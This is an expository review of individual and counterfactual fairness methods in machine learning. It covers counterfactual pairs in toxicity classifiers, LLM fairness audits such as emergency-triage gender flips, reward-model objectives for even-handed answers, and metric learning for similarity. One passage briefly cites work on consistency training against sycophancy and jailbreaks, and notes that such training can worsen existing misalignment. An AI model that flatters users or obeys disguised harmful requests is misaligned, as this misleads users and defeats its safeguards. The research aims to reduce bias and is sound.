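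A film example shows why the choice matters. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews in the data are positive. A classifier that reads only the reviewer's verdict, and always gets it right, will predict "positive" at those same rates. Because it ignores genre, it satisfies the first condition, but it fails the second because the rates differ. A penalty based on the second condition would push the classifier to equalise the rates, which would require it to recognise comedies and score the same praise lower in them.

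Veitch and colleagues observed this effect. They trained a classifier to predict whether an Amazon review was about clothing, and tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The first condition applies here because the product causes the text. Penalising violations of it made the classifier less sensitive to the swaps, while penalising violations of the second condition made the classifier more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

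In toxicity data, the text causes the label, because raters read the comment before they judge it. If identity terms and toxicity are correlated because both are common in political arguments, the theorem's condition is statistical parity. If they are correlated because the dataset includes only reported comments, the condition is equalised odds, under an extra assumption. A developer who downloads the data may not know which explanation is true.

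A classifier can also pass either statistical test and still give different answers to a counterfactual pair. Veitch and colleagues note that a pair penalty avoids both problems because it acts directly on individual answers and works the same way whatever caused the label. However, it requires someone to produce the pairs.

The relationship between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity is also disputed. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. A reply is titled *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Veitch and colleagues' theorem gives some support to the reply, since counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity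 under one causal structure and equalised odds under another. Demographic parity alone is weaker, because it doesn't determine which members of each group a bank approves. Rosenblatt would narrow that choice by also preserving the order of individuals within each group.

### Classifiers in 2026

Large language models now do much of the work that Garg and colleagues trained a small network to do, and they still give different answers when only the group changes. Wang and Song tested four such models from Chinese developers in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), using 421 hate speech templates, each filled in with the same seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. The first model changed its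 answer on 10.5% of the hateful templates when the group changed.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. They tended to describe "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but treated the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the two gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

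Wang and Song found that most differences on harmless statements disappeared once they compared identical templates, but the differences on hateful statements remained. A developer who penalises only non-toxic comments, because pairs of toxic ones may be asymmetric, therefore leaves out the comments on which these models were least consistent.

Developers can also use counterfactual pairs without retraining the model. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, do this with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of data. They give it a person's record and a copy with a different race, and save the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, at one of its 12 layers. The difference between the two sets gives a direction that represents race. They then add a multiple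 of this direction to the activations whenever the network makes a prediction, to counteract the influence of race.

They made the copies in two ways. In one, they changed only the race entry, as in the last column of the insurance table. In the other, they had a language model also change any other entries it predicted race would affect. They discarded 32% of the language model's copies for one dataset and 23% for the other because those copies conflicted with causal relationships estimated from the data.

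The two datasets were COMPAS and the records of young children whom doctors were assessing for urinary infections. Two kinds of copy and two datasets gave four directions, and Anderson and colleagues tried each on both datasets. In seven of the eight combinations, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell significantly:

| How they made the copies | Change in the effect of race | Change in accuracy |
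|---|---|---|
| Only race changed | −0.154 to −0.089, but +0.165 in one case | −0.055 to −0.010 |
| Language model adjusted other entries | −0.088 to −0.018 | −0.020 to 0 |

The exception was the direction they learned from simple swaps on COMPAS and applied to COMPAS itself. They suspect it failed because the swap did not change other entries that correlate strongly with race, such as prior offences. Directions learned on one dataset mostly worked on the other, which suggests that the network represents race similarly in both tasks.

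The evidence is still limited. It comes from one network with race as a binary attribute, and one of the sets of copies had only 271 pairs. The layer that Anderson and colleagues chose also seems to account for little of the effect, since switching it off reduced the influence of race by only 1.6%. Switching off any other layer reduced it by less, so race probably affects the predictions through many parts of the network.

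### Whether race is something one can swap

All these methods assume that the attribute can change while the rest of the input stays the same or adjusts in a known way. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) rejects this assumption for race. It criticises the view, common in law and social science, that discrimination can be detected by measuring the "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people.

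Kohler-Hausmann objects to this model because social meanings and practices make racial categories what they are, so race is not a separate part of a person that one could remove and replace. This objection is more basic than the familiar practical complaint that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. Calling an act discriminatory also means calling it wrong in a particular way. That judgment requires an account of what the category means and a moral theory of fair treatment, and neither can be derived from a measured difference between two hypothetical people.

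*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) applies a similar argument to causal diagrams, which show sex as a single node with arrows leading to its effects. If many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to have a sex in a given society, a modeller cannot isolate sex from them. The argument also counts against more careful counterfactuals, in which a model recomputes everything that depends on the attribute. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) nevertheless tries to build on Kohler-Hausmann's critique by using such counterfactuals, so that the comparison accounts for the differences that go with group membership.

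Garg and colleagues reply to the objection that their method alters a text and does not change anyone's identity. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in a comment is a well-defined operation that anyone can carry out and check. Some social scientists similarly defend experiments on discrimination by arguing that these experiments manipulate how a decision-maker perceives someone's race, not race itself.

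The reply is right about the edit, but it doesn't show that a classifier should give both texts the same answer. "That's so gay" is an insult because of what "gay" has come to mean, and "straight" has no such history. Asymmetric counterfactuals therefore illustrate another form of Kohler-Hausmann's point, that a word for a group carries social meaning the swap does not preserve. Researchers can use language models or crowdworkers to look for the affected pairs one by one, but doing so requires a view about what each word means and whom it harms.

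The reply is weaker still when the text represents a person, as a loan application does. If the bank approves Ben's file but rejects the copy marked "female", it has used the word in its decision. But many women's files differ from men's in other ways, such as years out of work to raise children, and the swap doesn't test how the bank treats those differences.

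## Counterfactual pairs in training and testing language models

Garg and colleagues could test a toxicity classifier on a counterfactual pair by subtracting one score from the other. A language model produces free text, which can't be compared this way. If a man and a woman each ask a bank's chatbot how a fixed-rate mortgage works, the two answers will almost never match word for word, and most of the differences won't matter.

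Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the requirement as

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x') for every h

where x and x' are the two prompts and Y is the model's answer. H(Y) stands for everything that matters in the answer: its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Nobody can write down H for open-ended text, so every practical method replaces it with something measurable.

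Dwork and colleagues' definition uses two distances, d between people and D between their outcomes. For loans, D is a simple subtraction, and d is hard to specify. When counterfactual pairs are used with free text, D is the harder one to specify. The developer knows that the two prompts are alike because she made one from the other, but she needs a way to tell whether the two answers are alike.

### A threshold on text similarity

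One option is to measure how similar the answers are and set a minimum threshold. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) does this with CAFFE, a framework modelled on software testing. A tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the similarity threshold. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts from a list of 1,508 stereotypes. In one pair, the first prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men, and the second asks the same about straight men. The test fails if the similarity between the answers is below the threshold, which is 0.7 in the paper's worked example and 0.9 in its experiments.

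Parziale and colleagues tried several similarity measures on 10,858 pairs. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compares texts using patterns in which words occur together. Another measure compares vectors that BERT, a small language model, computes for each text. At a threshold of 0.9, the two give very different verdicts:

| Model | Pairs that fail with LSA | Pairs that fail with BERT |
|---|---|---|
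| GPT-4o mini | 75.05% | at most 6.32% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.50% | below 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.56% | below 10% |

Parziale and colleagues chose LSA because it found the most failures. They had no independent record of which pairs the models treated unfairly, so they couldn't check whether those failures were real cases of unfairness. A measure that failed every pair would do even better by their criterion. The failure rate also depends on the similarity threshold. When GPT-4o mini answered questions, 71.3% of pairs failed at a threshold of 0.9, but the median similarity was 0.825, so no more than half would have failed at 0.8.

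The paper also gives no figure for how similar two answers to the same prompt would be, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure rate is harmless rewording. Some pairs are asymmetric counterfactuals, since gay men and straight men have different experiences to describe. Parziale and colleagues accept that a difference in meaning need not be a fairness bug, and they leave the final decision to the human tester.

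The choice of prompts can matter as much as the measure. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women at work. Stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but in less than 5% for all four when they asked for a human resources memo. They also warn that many audits discard refusals, although a model that answers one person and refuses the other has treated them very differently.

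### Pairs of emergency patients

The comparison is much simpler when the answer includes a number. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models to triage emergency patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They built 9,368 short case descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital, each with the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so the researchers invented them. In the counterfactual copy, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, becomes DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same pain and blood pressure.

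Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired because the complaint was linked to the patient's sex, such as a problem with the prostate or ovaries. They had already removed obstetric cases from the data. For the other 9,346 cases, they assumed that gender should make no difference to urgency. This is debatable for some of them, such as cases of abdominal pain. A doctor who sees a 25-year-old with this complaint has to consider an ectopic pregnancy if the patient is a woman.

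The flip rate is the share of pairs whose two members got different urgency levels. The direction ratio divides the number of flips that made the woman less urgent by the number that made the man less urgent. Young and Matthews also ran a blind version, without the name, age or gender:

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Flip rate, blind | Direction ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
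| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

All five flip rates exceed the 5% that Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute to chance. But the blind column suggests that chance plays a larger part for some models. Without the name, age and gender, the two cases in a pair have practically the same text, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave them different levels 11.9% of the time. Young and Matthews ran the same cases twice only on Gemini-3-Flash, where 2 of 499 results changed. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, most of the flips may be noise. The blind rate is only a rough guide to that noise, because removing the age also makes the cases more ambiguous.

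The direction ratio is more informative, since noise should harm women and men equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 770 pairs and the man less urgent in about 360. For chest pain, the figures were 91 and 10. The ratio fell to 1.00 when the model could not see the patient's details. Changing only the gender word gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02.

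A group-level audit could have missed this, because at each urgency level that DeepSeek assigned, the hospital had admitted women and men at nearly the same rate, with a gap of at most 1.3 percentage points.

Instructions did not reliably help. Telling the models to ignore demographics left DeepSeek's ratio at 2.12, and it raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the flip rate for every model except Gemini, which then put 93% of patients at level 1.

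### Why ordinary reinforcement learning never compares the pair

Developers usually make a language model helpful by reinforcement learning on a reward model. The reward model is a second network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, where people preferred y⁺. The training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so scores for different prompts have no common scale.

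Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, never compares scores across prompts. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three answers to a woman score 4, 6 and 8, and three answers to a man score 14, 16 and 18. After standardisation the two groups have identical rewards, so the difference of 10 between their averages has no effect on training.

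A difference in the *ranking* of answers does survive. To look for one, Demir and colleagues took answers from their starting model that needed no rewording for the other group, and used Skywork, a widely available reward model, to score each one under both prompts of a pair. The same answer scored 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black person, and 0.236 higher when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

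Most of this is a constant that GRPO cancels. But the advantage also depended on whom the model had written the answer for:

| Answers written for | Extra score under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White person | 0.331 |
| Black person | 0.153 |
| Man | 0.379 |
| Woman | 0.088 |

Half the difference between the two figures is about 0.09 for race and about 0.15 for gender. Demir and colleagues interpret this half-difference as a bonus for answers that suit the group named in the prompt. GRPO does not cancel the bonus, because some of the answers sampled for a prompt get more of it than others. Training therefore gradually teaches the model to answer the two people differently, even though no rater asked for that.

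### Four objectives that connect the two prompts

Demir and colleagues tried four ways to bring the second prompt into training. **Response matching** is the closest to Garg and colleagues' logit pairing. At each point in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of one. The objective penalises differences between these probabilities under the two prompts:

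GRPO loss + λ × average over tokens of D_JS(q, q')

Here q and q' are the two sets of probabilities after the same partial answer, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when q and q' are equal. A drawback is that the penalty also applies to harmless differences. If the next word is "she" with probability 0.9 under one prompt and 0.1 under the other, and "he" otherwise, the divergence is 0.37 out of a possible 0.69.

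The remaining objectives compare scores. Two of them use τ, a set of fixed rules that rewrites an answer for the other group. The rules turn "She can call tomorrow" into "He can call tomorrow" and leave phrases such as "White House" unchanged.

Take the mortgage question again, and suppose the model can give a plain answer or one with added remarks about the customer's gender and career breaks. The reward model scores the two answers, reworded where necessary, as follows:

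| Answer | Score for the woman | Score for the man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| With remarks on gender | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ordinary GRPO teaches the model to include the remarks for the woman, since 6 beats 5, and to leave them out for the man.

**Reward symmetrisation** replaces each score with the average under both prompts:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x', τ(y))]

The plain answer now has the higher score for both customers. But averaging does not penalise the gap in scores between them. If the remarks scored 10 for the woman instead of 6, their average would be 7 and the model would learn to make them to both customers.

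**Reward expectation matching** does penalise a gap. It adds the loss

½ (μ − μ')²

where μ and μ' are the average scores of the model's answers to the woman and to the man. GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so Demir and colleagues turn this loss into a correction:

new reward = GRPO reward − α × (m − m') × (r − m)

Here r is the answer's score, m is the average score of the *other* answers to the same prompt, and m' is the average for the other prompt. With α = 0.1, m = 7 and m' = 5, an answer that scores 8 loses 0.2 and one that scores 6 gains 0.2, which pulls the higher average down. Leaving the answer out of m keeps its score from biasing the estimated gap.

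This objective compares scores from different prompts, which have no common scale. **Transformed reward expectation matching** solves the problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt, and then again under the other prompt. The loss is

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y'))])² + ½ (E[r(x', y')] − E[r(x', τ(y))])²

where y is an answer to the woman, y' is an answer to the man, and E is the average. The mortgage scores show why this matters:

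| What the model does | Expectation matching | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks for the woman, plain answer for the man | ½(6 − 7)² = 0.5 | ½(6 − 5)² + ½(7 − 4)² = 5 |
| Plain answer for both | ½(5 − 7)² = 2 | ½(5 − 5)² + ½(7 − 7)² = 0 |

Treating the customers alike has a loss of zero after the transformation. It would otherwise have the higher loss, because the reward model scores everything in the man's conversation on a different scale.

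All three score-based objectives use the reward model in place of H. If the reward model gives a patronising answer and a respectful one the same score under both prompts, none of the objectives favours the respectful one.

### What Demir and colleagues trained and tested

They made 2,582 pairs from public collections of prompts, 1,636 comparing black and white people and 946 comparing women and men. Each pair has one of three labels:

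| Label | Pairs | Desired answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same content and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

These labels contain the human judgment that the method needs in place of a similarity metric. People supplied that judgment indirectly, since domain experts helped write a labelling policy and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied it. Demir and colleagues concede that the labels rest on contestable views about when a person's group should matter.

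The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is small by 2026 standards. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that never mention a person, to minimize its initial demographic bias. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs, with 16 sampled answers per prompt, using either ordinary GRPO or one of the four objectives.

Demir and colleagues tested the results on three forced-choice benchmarks. DiscrimEval presents 70 scenarios that require a yes-or-no decision, and measures how much the odds of a "yes" change with race or gender. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Difference Awareness mixes questions where groups should be treated equally with questions where they shouldn't. The researchers used 1,819 of its items, 698 of which call for equal treatment.

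For open-ended answers, they used three language models as judges. Each judge scored an answer on whether its substance would stay the same for the other group, whether it assumed the same level of ability, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided unrequested comments about the person's group. The judges saw one answer at a time and had to infer its counterpart, so they did not compare the pair directly either. All three gave the same score in 81% of cases, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26, partly because most scores were near the maximum.

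### What the training changed

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful and less even-handed. Of the five versions, it finished with the largest DiscrimEval gap, the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment, and the judges' lowest scores on all four criteria. The other objectives reached a similar reward on prompts that don't mention anyone, so reducing the bias did not lower general quality much by that measure.

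Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests and much worse on open answers. When a white user asked how to reach a savings goal, the model gave general advice and a statement that race had no bearing on the question. It referred a black user with the same question to black-led financial institutions and churches. The judges gave this pair 57.8 out of 100, yet the average divergence per token was only 0.005. Most tokens in an answer are nearly the same whoever is asking, so the few that start a different line of advice barely affect the average, even though the rest of each answer follows from them.

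Reward symmetrisation reduced stereotypes and differences in tone, but the model added paragraphs of commentary about gender or race. Demir and colleagues suspect that such paragraphs score well under both prompts. In one of their samples, a man who asked about mortgages got a plain comparison, while a woman got a comparison and a warning that variable rates are riskier for women because of career interruptions.

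The judges gave the highest scores to the model trained with the transformed objective. When asked how to find a Medicare plan for a white or a black grandmother, it gave almost the same advice for both, and the pair of responses scored 95.3. After ordinary GRPO, the responses to the same prompts scored 46.9 because the one for the black grandmother called for "culturally competent" support and recommended searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". These are chosen examples, but the ranking also held on average.

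Demir and colleagues tried three values of α for the transformed objective and chose 0.1 because it gave the highest judge score. They did not run the same search for plain expectation matching, so this choice may have slightly favoured the transformed objective in the final comparison.

All the objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none restored the starting model's invariance. The model trained with reward expectation matching still finished with a DiscrimEval gap far above the starting model's. The starting model set a high standard for equal treatment but a low one for helpfulness.

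The methods scored similarly on BBQ. The model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased on BBQ than the starting model, though its open answers got worse, so a developer who relied on BBQ alone would have concluded that training had improved fairness.

The results also cover only people whose race or gender the prompt states explicitly. The rules in τ do not change names, and real users more often reveal their group through their name or how they write.

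### Changing the reward model or copying a clean answer

Demir and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses it. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, constrain the reward model itself. Their training is a game like the one that Jung and colleagues use for elicited pairs:

minimise over the reward model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: preference loss + λ × constraint violations

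The constraint can be demographic parity, equalised odds or what the paper calls counterfactual fairness. The last requires that, among people who share a permitted attribute such as age, the reward model's average probability of ranking the human-preferred answer higher be nearly equal across groups. This differs from the causal definition of counterfactual fairness and involves no pairs of prompts. On US census data about employment, the constraint reduced the corresponding gap from 0.062 to 0.042, and accuracy hardly changed.

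Choi and colleagues prove that fairness between group averages carries over from a reward model to the language model trained on it. But a reward model could agree with human preferences equally often for women and men and still give each group higher scores for answers written with that group in mind.

Consistency training needs no reward model. It starts from a clean prompt, one without the detail that should not matter, and samples an answer y from the model before training. It then trains the model to produce y for the other versions of the prompt as well, by minimising

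−Σ log π(y | x)

over those versions x, where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer y. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with matching the model's internal activations on the two prompts. Training on answers gave better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

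Their aim was to stop models from flattering users or obeying disguised harmful requests, but a developer could use the same loss on demographic pairs, with a prompt that omits race and gender as the clean one. Demir and colleagues object that such a prompt may not exist and that the model may not behave well on it. The second concern has some support, since *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. Training the model to closely copy its response to the clean prompt would also penalise harmless changes of name or pronoun.

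### When the two groups should get different answers

A model that gives everyone the same answer will sometimes be wrong. For example, US law makes men but not women liable for the draft, and it requires employers to reasonably accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume equal treatment is always correct.

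The Difference Awareness suite has 16,000 questions in eight benchmarks. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. The main score is the model's accuracy on the questions that call for a distinction. Guessing among the three options gives 1/3, and a model that always chooses "both the same" gets zero.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact, such as who must legally register for the draft, from questions of value, such as whether it is worse to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call an atheist one. The answer to the second question depends on a view about harm, and they argue that a benchmark should state that view openly. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire. For instance, asking a model to correct its own prejudice can make it ignore real differences.

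Demir and colleagues checked for this problem by training on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together. They applied the fairness objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the other prompts. This separation worked better than Garg and colleagues' attempt to exempt some pairs, which failed because the penalty also affected the exempt pairs. On dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell during ordinary GRPO but stayed close to the starting level with reward symmetrisation and the transformed objective. Scores on invariant pairs were also higher than with ordinary GRPO.

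Even so, the model trained with the transformed objective correctly answered fewer of the questions that require a distinction than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The mixed data also removed the advantage on DiscrimEval, where all the methods ended with the same gap.

Such errors may not mean that a model is unaware of the difference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often default to equal treatment because they have to identify a relevant difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Across ten models and four benchmarks, its method of asking the model to do these one at a time gave significantly better results than asking for the decision directly.

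## What is gained and lost without a metric

Using an auditor, elicited pairs or counterfactual pairs avoids having to write down a similarity metric. Someone still has to judge who is similar to whom, and those judgments imply a function d that the model is supposed to respect. Writing out d makes it easier to see whom each method protects.

### The distances behind the answers

Suppose the tolerance α is 0.10, and the auditor accepts a gap of 0.14 between Amira and Ben but objects to a gap of 0.16. Her distance for them is then between 0.04 and 0.06, and asking her about gaps between 0.14 and 0.16 would narrow it further. An auditor therefore has a distance for every pair, even if she could never state it, though the distance will change from one time to the next if her standards drift.

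Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, say that methods with a violation oracle can be viewed as metric learning combined with enforcement. That describes Gillen and colleagues' method well, because their lender estimates the distances as it lends, but it fits Bechavod and colleagues' method less well because their learner never estimates a distance.

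The other two methods imply much cruder functions. Suppose a loan officer said before training that Amira and Ben should be treated the same and that Amira should do at least as well as Carla, but nobody asked about Ben and Carla. Separately, a developer copies each file and changes only the gender. The implied distances are as follows, where 0 requires equal treatment and 1 means no constraint, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1:

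| Comparison | Auditor | Elicited pairs | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira and Ben | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Amira and Carla | 0.40 | 0 if Carla does better, 1 if Amira does | 1 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben and his edited copy | never compared | 1 | 0 |

The elicited pairs protect Ben a little more than the table suggests. Amira and Ben must have the same probability, and Carla may not do better than Amira, so Carla cannot do better than Ben. Nothing limits how much better Ben may do than Carla.

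The counterfactual pairs do not constrain any of the three comparisons between real people. The bank can approve Amira and reject Ben with certainty, however similar their files, as long as it treats each applicant's edited copies the same way as the original. A rule that approves every application received before noon and rejects the rest would pass the test. Adding more attributes to the list would not help, because each new pair still links a file to a copy of itself. No chain of pairs leads from Amira to Ben unless an edited copy of one file matches the other.

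When similarity is known for only some pairs, one response is to predict which others are similar. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks, where a dissimilar pair can look the same in the data as a pair nobody has judged. The method trains a model to treat the two members of each known similar pair alike, predicts which other pairs are similar, adds the most likely of these and some random ones, and repeats. It improved individual fairness on six real networks while keeping accuracy high. A bank could use this method to extend protection to Amira and Ben, but the protection would depend on a prediction that they are similar, which is a form of metric learning.

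### Learning a metric from easier questions

Researchers who learn the metric directly must ask questions that people can answer. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies on a fair-minded human arbiter, who mostly judges which of two people is more like a third and gives as few numeric distances as possible.

It starts by choosing one applicant, r, as a representative. The arbiter's comparisons sort everyone else by distance from r, and a few numeric answers then put a scale on the sorted list. The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from r:

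d_r(x, x') = |d(r, x) − d(r, x')|

The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances to a representative. By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds the true distance. Underestimating is safe for fairness because it only makes the constraint stricter. If Carla is the representative, Amira and Ben are both 0.40 away from her, so their estimated distance is 0, while their true distance is 0.05. To lose less information, Ilvento uses several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

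Sorting 1,000 applicants relative to one representative takes about 10,000 comparisons. If distances may be off by 0.05, the arbiter must also give a few dozen numeric answers, far fewer than the 499,500 needed to cover every pair. But one representative is rarely enough. In one of Ilvento's examples, 31% of people have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. At that density, the formula requires about 155 random representatives for 95% confidence, which means about 1.5 million comparisons.

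The method also needs a true metric. The auditor in the earlier example put Amira and Dev 0.90 apart, although she considered both close to Ben. With Amira as the representative, the estimated distance between Ben and Dev is |0.05 − 0.90| = 0.85, while the auditor's figure is 0.10. The bank could therefore treat Ben and Dev very differently even though the auditor considers them similar. Bechavod and colleagues' learner avoids this error because it never combines answers about different pairs into a distance.

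Ilvento's main results also assume that all arbiters agree, never change their minds and answer consistently. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the arbiter's numerical answers and lets the arbiter declare a comparison "too close to call".

Olson and colleagues don't ask the expert for numbers, and they allow the expert to make mistakes. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. If the squared distance from Amira is 1 for Ben and 3 for Carla, the expert names Ben as the more similar with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. When the distances are almost equal, the expert is about equally likely to name either person. The algorithm makes a first estimate of the distances from the expert's answers, then adjusts a Mahalanobis matrix by gradient descent to make those answers as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that, after enough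 steps, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n people.

The experiments included each possible comparison with probability one half. For the 120 people in the synthetic datasets, that comes to about 840,000 answers, or 2,300 hours of work at ten seconds each. A computer gave the answers using a randomly generated metric, even when the features came from real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes. Networks trained to be fair under the estimated metric were equally fair under the true one to within 1%. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover a Mahalanobis metric, but they don't test whether people's judgments follow one.

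Mukherjee and colleagues offer two methods that rely on simpler judgments. EXPLORE uses yes-or-no judgments of whether two individuals are comparable to fit a Mahalanobis distance under which comparable pairs are close. FACE starts from a group whose members should all count as alike, such as a set of first names. It finds the directions in which they vary most and ignores those directions when measuring distance.

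FACE works badly if members of a group also differ in ways that matter. In Mukherjee and colleagues' bound, the error that more data cannot remove is 0.1 if the irrelevant variation is 11 times as large as the relevant variation. If it is only twice as large, this error is 1, which makes the bound useless. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about who is comparable.

Both methods were tested on word embeddings (vectors that represent words), treating 1,200 popular baby names as comparable. At its best setting, each method removed five of seven unwanted associations, such as the one between male names and careers. Three harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness, remained.

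EXPLORE was also applied to census data on income. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite sexes and in the same income bracket, so the outcome the model had to predict also determined who was similar. Training with the resulting metric raised the consistency of predictions across marital status from 0.848 to 0.966, where 1 is perfect, but the same training method had already reached 0.934 with an earlier metric. Balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. No person judged any of these pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method captures human views.

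### What a bank can check before it deploys

A bank with a learned metric can calculate the distance between any two applicants. Before launching a new model, it can count how many pairs of applicants in its files the model would treat unfairly under that metric. It can also publish the metric, so that a consumer group can object to the weight on postcodes.

The substitutes for a metric let the bank test less. With elicited pairs, it can test a new model on the stored pairs and estimate an average for the rest. With counterfactual pairs, it can test any file, but only against that file's counterfactual copies. A bank with an auditor has to show her the new model's predictions, because it can't tell from her complaints about the old model which gaps she would accept.

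But checks against a learned metric are only as accurate as the metric. Mukherjee and colleagues' fairness guarantee for the final model includes a term that grows in proportion to the metric's error. The bank could estimate that error by setting aside some of the human answers and testing how well the metric predicts them.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* uses numeric distances for a random sample of pairs without fitting a metric to them. It requires that, for each of many sets of pairs, the average gap in predictions exceed the average distance by no more than a small constant. The sets can be any that a simple rule, such as a short decision tree, picks out. The paper explains that a small sample of distances is enough to protect all the subpopulations that such rules identify, though not every possible subpopulation.

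Averages can hide individual violations. The three pairs formed by Amira, Ben and Carla have gaps of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.10, which average 0.23, and distances of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.40, which average 0.28. A set of these three pairs meets the requirement, even though the bank treats Amira far better than Ben. The requirement protects Ben only if one of the simple rules picks out a set made up mostly of pairs like his and Amira's.

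### Who is similar, and how large a gap is acceptable

When people agree that two applicants are similar, they still have to decide how far apart the applicants' scores may be. Shah treats these as separate questions and works out how much each answer helps an institution that has to adjust its existing scores. Shah measures an adjustment, or repair, by the largest change it makes to anyone's score.

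In Shah's example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the current standard allows a gap of 1/3 between neighbours. A new standard will lower the limit to 1/6, either for the two outer pairs or for the middle pair.

| What the new scores must satisfy | New scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limit on the outer pairs | 1/12, 1/4, 3/4, 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Stricter limit on the middle pair | 1/12, 5/12, 7/12, 11/12 | 1/12 |
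| Stricter limit on the outer pairs, and the current standard | 1/6, 1/3, 2/3, 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Stricter limit on all three pairs | 1/4, 5/12, 7/12, 3/4 | 1/4 |

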